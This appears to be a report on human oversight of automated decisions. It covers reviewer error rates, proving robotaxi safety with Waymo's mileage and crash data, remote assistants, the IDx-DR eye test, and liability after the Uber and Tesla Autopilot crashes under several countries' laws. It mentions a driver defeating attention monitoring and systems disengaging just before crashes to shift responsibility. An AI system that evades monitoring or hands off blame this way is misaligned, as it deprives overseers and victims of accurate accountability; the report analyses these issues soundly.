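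Review also helps more with a weak system, but a bank with a good model can still benefit by sending the officer only the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the model with a 2% error rate gives its lowest confidence scores to 100 of 1,000 applications, and 12 of its 20 errors are among them. If the officer reviews only those 100, she corrects 6 errors and reverses about 2 correct decisions. The final error rate is about 1.6%, compared with 2% without any review and 2.96% if she reviews everything. This works only if the model's errors are concentrated among its low-confidence decisions. The officer will never see the other 8 errors, so someone should still check a random sample of the remaining applications.

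The evidence on time is less direct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. An employer who allows thirty seconds for a file that takes five minutes to read is therefore likely to get a signature without a review. But more time may not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six patients, more than twelve minutes each, and the wrong advice still misled many of them.

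Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong, and in many jobs they can't. A judge learns when someone she released commits a crime, but never learns that someone she jailed would have come to court. A loan officer hears about borrowers who default, but seldom about refused applicants who would have repaid. Both can repeat the same mistake for years without noticing.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested something close to feedback in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians.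 The rating indicated which advice to doubt, but not how well the physicians had judged it, and it could be wrong if all the models shared a blind spot.

Airport security uses a more direct method. Screening machines sometimes project a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns at once whether she caught it. A bank could add a few applications that the model is known to have misjudged to the officer's queue each week, along with some it judged correctly. The officer would learn from her mistakes, and the bank could estimate her d and f, which it needs in order to tell whether her review does any good.

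## Whether a system can be shown safe without a person to correct it

A bank that has never measured its loan officer's *d* and *f* knows only how often the final decisions are wrong. Suppose 3% of them are wrong and she never changes a correct output to a wrong one. The model's own error rate is then 6% if she catches half of its errors, and 30% if she catches nine in ten. The bank's records would show the same 3% in both cases, so they are little help to a manager who wants to let the model send out the letters without her review.

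Testing a model alone also doesn't show how well it will perform when a person reviews its output. In the earlier example, the officer's review made the better model's results worse, which nobody could have predicted from such a test.

When a safety driver brakes in time during a test of a driverless car, there is no crash to record, so a low crash rate may reflect a good system or an alert driver. To learn how well the system drives alone, the company has to test it without a safety driver, possibly for a great many miles.

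### How many miles are enough

In 2016, two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, worked out how many. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose that deaths in a fleet's crashes occur at a constant rate of *r* per mile, and that one death doesn't make another more likely. The chance of driving *m* miles without a death is then exp(−*rm*). Once this chance has fallen to 5%, a fleet with no deaths has shown with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than *r*:

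exp(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

For the human rate, this gives about 275 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and was adding more than 4 million a week. But the 275 million figure applies only if nobody has died. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but a fair comparison has to count it because the human death rate also includes crashes that a driver didn't cause. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and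 the fleet needs about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has driven too little to test for a difference in deaths.

These distances would show only that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. A fleet would need to drive 550 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is at most half of theirs. For some questions, Kalra and Paddock's estimates reach hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing their cars. Waymo has since built up its miles largely by running a taxi service, so this evidence arrived after the decision to release the cars, which it would ideally have informed.

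Simulation can supply some evidence earlier. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their system in place of one driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but human crashes include only the mistakes that people make, so this test can't reveal situations that people handle easily and the software doesn't.

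### Waymo's crash record

Showing that a system is safe takes far fewer miles for more common harms. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse. Waymo publishes comparisons with human drivers for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human figures exclude freeways and come from police reports and traffic estimates for the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most.

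| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |

The intervals in the table follow from Waymo's crash counts if we treat the human rates as exact. For example, Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85% below 58.

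The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end crashes, including those in which its vehicle was hit from behind, while human drivers would have had 169.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes its mileage and the list of crashes it counted. Its researchers also published earlier results in a peer-reviewed journal. After 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). After 56.7 million miles, they found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

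The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

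In a more independent analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS researchers judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes over about 50 million miles were serious enough for a police report, or about 1.3 per million miles. The national figure for 2022 was 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, although it includes freeways and country roads. Some comparisons instead use the number of crashes per million miles, which was 1.9. This makes driverless fleets look worse than they are, because a collision between two human drivers counts as one crash over both cars' miles, while a fleet counts every crash that any of its cars is in.

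### Objections to the human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in an area, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The UN rules described earlier set a higher standard, that of a competent and careful driver. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. That is a fair reply, but it remains unclear how much of the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be left if Waymo's cars were compared only with those drivers.

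The correction for unreported crashes is also uncertain. The benchmark uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, which may be wrong for a particular city. But without any correction, the human rate would still be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. The difference would disappear only if all the errors together made the human rate more than five times too high.

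Waymos often travel empty between rides, which could lower the injury figures because nobody is inside to be hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous or disruptive driving that doesn't end in a collision. More than 20 Waymos in Austin and 6 in Atlanta passed school buses that had their stop signs out, according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). These incidents don't affect the figures in the table unless a Waymo hit something. The figures also leave out the traffic jams on 4 July 2026 and the failures during a power cut that brought Waymo under scrutiny in San Francisco (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026).

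### What is known about other companies

The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it had no mileage for the other companies. It counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, including those with a safety driver. Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi business, had 50, and Amazon's Zoox had 10. We can't tell from these counts whether Zoox's cars are safer, because they may have driven much less.

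*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes instead of the crash rate, because the mileage needed to calculate a rate is missing. It covers driverless operation by every company that reports to NHTSA, from 2021 to 2024. If a system is especially good at intersections, for instance, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This comparison can show where automated cars have unusual strengths or weaknesses. But a company that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so the method can't show whether any of these companies is safer than human drivers.

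Hidden supervision also weakens Tesla's evidence. In January 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were driving with no safety monitor in the car. According to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Tesla appeared to have people following the robotaxis in other cars. An empty driver's seat therefore does not prove that a system drove unsupervised.

### The people who help from a distance

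A Waymo car can ask a remote assistant for advice when it encounters something ambiguous, and it can reject that advice. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that an answer takes seconds on average and that the car usually resolves the question itself. Waymo says its assistants never steer or drive the cars. Some American staff can make a stopped car move slowly out of a traffic lane, but by February 2026 they had done so only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

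Assistants who need seconds to answer can't brake for a child who runs into the road, so they probably don't explain Waymo's low crash rate in sudden emergencies. They may prevent other crashes, for example by telling a car that the road ahead is closed. Waymo's crash record therefore reflects the software and the assistants together. If the company halved the number of assistants or replaced them with another AI system, the record might no longer be a good guide to how safe the cars are.

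It would help to know how often the assistants step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, reports that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose this: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Tesla called the figure a trade secret. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks the companies are hiding how limited their systems are, but the refusals are consistent with either explanation.

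Waymo's staffing figures put an upper limit on the average amount of human help per ride. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, which provide more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or less than two minutes per ride, so the assistants aren't watching every trip. But if an average request takes thirty seconds, they would have time for three on every ride, and the figures therefore don't prove that help is rare.

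The assistants can also make a situation more dangerous. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, although all seven companies told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. An assistant could also give incorrect information in the earlier example of the empty bag.

A shortage of assistants can affect many cars at once. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent an unusually large number of requests to confirm that they could cross intersections with dark traffic lights. The cars had to wait longer than usual for answers because there were so many requests. Calculations based on average demand wouldn't reveal this problem, because the outage caused many cars to need help at the same time.

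### An eye test without a clinician

In medicine, a trial can sometimes test a system on its own much faster. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease, and no clinician has to interpret the images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study that led the FDA to authorise the system. Abràmoff founded the company that makes it. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, but no history of diabetic retinopathy, at ten primary care sites in the United States. Existing staff photographed the patients' retinas after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took better and wider images, which an independent reading centre graded to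 establish who had the disease.

The researchers could compare results for 819 people. The system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it detected, was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), against a target of 85%. Its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), against a target of 82.5%. The system found 37 of the 38 cases that the photographs showed to be sight-threatening.

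A trial this small can be informative because the disease is common. Nearly a quarter of participants had it, partly because the researchers recruited extra people at higher risk. Driving deaths are much rarer, with human drivers in the US travelling tens of millions of miles for each one. Missing data still matter in the smaller trial. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 participants, and if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

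If the system reports the disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist, who can catch a false alarm. If it reports no disease, the patient usually goes home until the next annual screening. Nobody checks that result, even though a patient whose disease is missed could lose their sight. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people who received a negative result had the disease, about one in 23. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that taking clinicians out of the process also removes continual feedback. Without it, a clinic may not learn about the patients the system missed.

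The system also didn't flag 6 people with a sign of possible glaucoma, which it wasn't designed to detect but a clinician might have noticed in the images. But ophthalmologists also miss cases. In earlier studies with the same grading standard, ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. The trial had no group examined by ophthalmologists, so it can't show directly that the system outperforms them.

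Without an autonomous AI test, many patients would have no eye examination at all, so a test that misses some cases can still prevent blindness if it reaches them. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations. In a randomised trial called ACCESS, all the young people offered the AI test completed their screening.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". Accepting liability is easier when the system has one task, a narrow group of patients and a measured error rate. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system.

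Results outside the trial have been broadly similar. A Dutch study found a sensitivity of 79% to 91% and a specificity of 85% to 94%, depending on the grading standard, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in their trial to harder conditions, including photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff and a stricter reference standard. Based on the laboratory result alone, a hospital would have expected the system to miss 3 of every 100 patients with the disease, but in primary care it missed about 13.

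### New places and new software

A system can also do worse in a new city, and the first results there are weak evidence of its safety. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparisons because its cars had driven too few miles there. By the following June, Waymo was reporting no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 over the same distance, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). However, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of the same result.

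Waymo can argue that its record elsewhere makes good results in Atlanta more likely, and the argument is reasonable for cities with similar streets and weather. It is much weaker for places with regular snow, because the cities in Waymo's comparisons get hardly any. Freeways also need separate evidence, since higher speeds leave less time to react and make crashes more severe.

Software updates are a harder problem because they can change every car in the fleet. The makers of IDx-DR locked their software before the trial, so the results describe one version. Waymo's figures combine many versions, though most of its miles are recent. The company can't test each release's death rate separately. At 4 million miles a week, driving 275 million miles would take well over a year, and Waymo would probably have released new software long before then.

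If an update doubled the rate of crashes with serious injury or death, Waymo would expect about 1.2 such crashes over three months and 52 million miles instead of 0.6, and could easily see one or none in either case. If the update also doubled the rate of all injury crashes, they would rise from about 35 to 70, which the company should notice well before the end of the three months. But an update that made only the rarest and worst crashes more common could stay in use for a long time before the increase showed up in the crash figures.

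## Who is held responsible when the outcome is harmful

After a fatal crash, a court, an insurer and perhaps a prosecutor must decide who is responsible, even if nobody yet knows how safe the fleet is as a whole. The simplest rule would hold a person responsible if she was driving, or the company if its system was. Critics of automation fear that responsibility often stays with the person nearest the controls.

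Responsibility for a crash can mean at least three things, and different parties may bear them. A traffic penalty, such as a fine for running a red light, punishes someone for breaking a rule even if nobody was hurt. Criminal liability for a death usually requires serious carelessness or worse. Compensation goes to the victim, and an insurer or a company may owe it without having done anything wrong.

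### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the situation critics fear a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for an accident over which she had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation, whether or not anyone planned it.

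One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading information, and the managers had ignored a recurring fault.

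Elish finds a less obvious version of this problem in how regulators certify autopilots. They consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification has no category for a fault in how the pilot and autopilot work together, so when the pilot then fails, as on the Air France flight described earlier, only the pilot is left to blame. The user of a Level 3 car that gives exactly the required notice could be blamed in the same way.

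Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of it. Elish limits her argument to how people perceive blame, mainly in America. Her concept helps predict whom people will blame in the first days after an accident, but she doesn't offer a theory of who should be legally liable.

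### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, and a paid operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

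| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Starts looking down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
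| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time her classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't correctly predict where she was going. Yet Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

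The car was 350 feet (107 metres) from Herzberg when the system first detected her. At the speed it was travelling, it could stop in about 28 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's software allowed.

Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe.

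Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere and that the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Uber had still removed a useful layer of protection.

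The operator's own conduct makes her a less clear example of a moral crumple zone. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and a clear line of sight. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a person near the crossing point from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

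The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had no dedicated safety manager, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the video of this operator at work.

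Elish recounts that within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault". Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In 2019, a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

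The case therefore fits Elish's concept only in part. The operator had real control and neglected her job, so it was reasonable to blame her. But prosecutors charged no one else, although many people at Uber had made the decisions that left Herzberg's life dependent on one employee's attention. Proving that the operator watched a show is easier than proving that a particular manager committed a crime by removing the second operator.

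### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike the Uber operator, who was an employee, the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* was a customer. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, overriding Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

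The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it didn't brake or sound a warning. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking. They agreed that McGee could have avoided the crash or made it less severe by doing what a Level 2 driver is supposed to do. He admitted that he, not the car, was responsible for watching for stop signs.

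Although the driving task was McGee's, Judge Beth Bloom let the case against Tesla go to trial. She held that McGee's admission didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

A manufacturer can share liability with a driver because it answers for its own conduct, not for the driver's. McGee, the driver, had a duty to drive carefully, and Tesla had a separate duty to sell a car that was reasonably safe, including when drivers misused it in foreseeable ways. The maker of an electric saw likewise has to fit a guard, even though users should keep their fingers away from the blade.

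Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes two main claims about the design. The first was that Tesla hadn't restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Tesla instructed drivers in the owner's manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but let them switch it on along two-lane county roads like McGee's. The second claim was that the car did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. Tesla's own data recorded this misuse, so the company can hardly argue that it was unforeseeable.

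Causation is the weakest part of the case against Tesla. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. No one can establish what McGee would have done in a different car, so the jury had to judge whether Autopilot had contributed substantially to his inattention, or whether a better design would have prevented the collision.

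According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owes 33% of the combined $129 million, or about $42.6 million, because the jury held McGee responsible for the rest. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Most of the $243 million Tesla owes is therefore not compensation, although it goes to the plaintiffs.

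Tesla's liability also depended on who was hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, according to Marquette Law School, and in most American states a driver who was 67% responsible would recover nothing from Tesla. The company could therefore owe $243 million when its design contributes to a bystander's death, but nothing when the same design contributes to a driver's.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to set aside the $243 million verdict against Tesla (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, denying any defect and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th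 Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

### Four sets of rules for cars that drive themselves

At Level 3 and above, legislators can no longer assume that a driver is watching the road. Britain, Germany, China and California have responded in different ways.

| Jurisdiction | Traffic violation while the system drives | Criminal liability | Compensation for victims |
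|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | User is immune, and the regulator can penalise the authorised company | User is immune for how the car drives, but the company can commit offences over safety information | Insurer pays, then may claim from whoever was at fault |
| Germany | User of a Level 3 car remains its driver, but a fine requires fault | Depends on personal fault | Owner is liable without fault, and the owner's insurer pays |
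| China | Under the draft law, manufacturer or importer answers | Depends on the ordinary criminal law | Ordinary accident rules apply, with claims against the manufacturer for defects |
| California | Police can send the manufacturer a notice | Depends on the ordinary criminal law | Depends on ordinary rules on negligence and defective products |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to assigning responsibility according to who or what performs the task. It creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone who sits at the controls while an authorised feature drives. The user-in-charge commits no offence if the car runs a red light or drives dangerously. This immunity covers only how the car drives, so she must still insure it, keep it roadworthy, park it legally, make sure that children wear seat belts, and stay sober and otherwise fit to drive.

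An authorised company must take responsibility for how each car drives. If the car falls short of the required standard, the regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend its authorisation. Giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding it, is a crime, with heavier penalties if the deception is linked to a death or serious injury. The government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

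Under a British law from 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. Victims don't have to prove what was wrong with the software, which few of them could afford to do.

Under German road traffic law, someone who switches on a Level 3 driving feature is still the car's driver, although she may turn her attention away from the road. She must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts her or when obvious circumstances require it. For Level 4 vehicles, a 2021 amendment instead requires a "technical supervisor", who can shut the vehicle down or approve manoeuvres remotely.

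In Germany, victims' compensation depends much less on who was driving, because the owner (strictly, the vehicle's keeper) is liable whether or not anyone was at fault. The law doubles the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries to €10 million when an automated system was driving. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer. New EU rules make this easier for products sold after 9 December 2026, because they treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect in some cases that are too complex to prove.

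China's draft changes mainly concern traffic penalties. 武 reported that the draft revision of the road traffic law, which had its first reading in the legislature on 25 August 2026, required the manufacturer or importer to answer for violations committed while the automated driving function was active. The revision was still a draft in late November. Cui Dongshu, who heads a Chinese car industry group, told 武 that the carmaker now bears responsibility whenever the system is active. His description fits fines, but compensation follows other rules.

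China's Supreme People's Court set out rules on liability for crashes involving intelligent cars in a 2026 opinion, which lawyers explain in Legal Daily's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026). Courts start from the ordinary rules on traffic accidents. If a defect caused the crash, victims can claim from the manufacturer or seller without proving carelessness. If a defect and the driver's mistake together caused it, the driver and the manufacturer or seller each pay a share, much as in *Benavides*. Consumers can also claim if a company's advertising misled them about what the car could do.

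In China, drivers of Level 2 cars are penalized for what the system does. If it runs a red light, the driver gets the fine and the points. In a case the Supreme People's Court has made a model for other courts, a drunk man surnamed Wang switched on a Level 2 system, fooled its monitoring with an illegal device, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car drove on until it stopped and blocked a road. The court held that he was still the driver, and sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. Nobody else had control of the car, and Wang had disabled the device meant to keep him attentive, so he is a poor example of a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

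In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but they couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Since July 2026, officers in the state have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice carries no fine, but the manufacturer has to pass it on to the state's motor vehicle department, which can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit. That could deter a manufacturer more than a fine for each violation would, but only if the department acts on the notices.

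### Responsibility during a handover

All of these rules become harder to apply when the system is returning control to the driver. Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 130 km/h issues a takeover request four seconds before it would reach stationary traffic. The user responds after 2.72 seconds, the average in the studies described earlier. She then has about 46 metres left and needs 93 to stop. Because she is driving when the car crashes, she would be held responsible under a rule based only on who was in control at the moment of impact, even though the system had created the situation.

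In Britain, the person behind the wheel is immune until she takes control or the handover period ends. After that she is legally a driver again, and a court would have to ask what a careful driver could have done in the remaining second. In Germany, she has done what the law requires if she took over without delay. The owner's insurer would compensate the victims and could argue that the car's late request to take over was a defect. A carmaker's legal expert says in Legal Daily that late requests have already led to crashes.

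A user who has fallen asleep and doesn't respond is more clearly at fault. Her immunity in Britain ends with the handover period, even though she hasn't touched the controls, and in Germany she has broken her duty to stay alert. But sleeping users are foreseeable, so the manufacturer is also responsible for what the car does next. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend may be defective even if its user should have been awake. China's draft law holds the manufacturer responsible only while the function is active, but it is unclear whether this includes the seconds in which a car is stopping after an unanswered request.

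A system might also switch itself off just before a crash. Autopilot did so about 1.65 seconds before McGee's crash, and 武 reports that the Chinese industry expects such cases to need clarification. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes if the system was active at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so switching off just before a crash doesn't keep it out of their statistics. Under a similar rule for liability, a manufacturer would gain nothing by having the system hand over control at the last moment.

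Reliable records matter as much as the rule for assigning responsibility. Germany requires cars with Level 3 features to record the time and place whenever control passes between driver and system. But the manufacturer, which may be the defendant, often holds the most detailed data. Marquette Law School reports suggestions at the *Benavides* trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash.

### Doctors who follow or reject wrong advice

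When software only advises a doctor, she makes the final decision and is usually liable if it causes harm. In the United States, she is liable for malpractice if her care falls below what a competent doctor would provide and this harms the patient. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this standard to AI advice. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation to depart from standard care may be liable for the harm. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation and gives standard care is generally not liable, even if the patient would have done better with the AI's treatment. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway.

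Jurors may judge a doctor's mistake more harshly if she rejected a correct warning from an AI. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too, although the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow the software even when she doubts it, and may order unnecessary scans to protect herself.

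If the software is defective, the patient or the doctor may have a claim against its maker, but the maker can reply that a qualified professional was supposed to check the advice. That defence is weak if the hospital gave the doctor thirty seconds to check it and the maker knew that hospitals used the product this way. The maker of the eye test IDx-DR gave up this defence by accepting liability itself.

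## Which safeguards carry over and which do not

A hospital that uses advisory software usually relies on safeguards besides the doctor's signature, such as warnings, accuracy tests and a complaints procedure. If it later lets the software act alone, it has to find out which of them still protect patients. Some will work as before, but others depended on the doctor in ways nobody wrote down.

One way to find out is to ask what each safeguard needs in order to work. The cases described so far suggest four conditions to look for:

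- a pause before the output takes effect
- a person who can judge the output independently
- a workload that this person can handle
- a safe state to fall back to when something goes wrong

If a safeguard depends on a condition that automation removes, the organisation has to alter or replace it. This test is an inference from the evidence in the earlier sections, not an established method. It applies to simple devices as well as procedures. A rule that two people must sign every large payment works only if both signers can pause, judge the payment independently and manage their workload. A fuse works without a person, but it is a suitable safeguard only where cutting the power is safe.

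### Ten common safeguards

The table applies the test to a move from decision support to unsupervised automation.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Does it carry over? | Reason, and what has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
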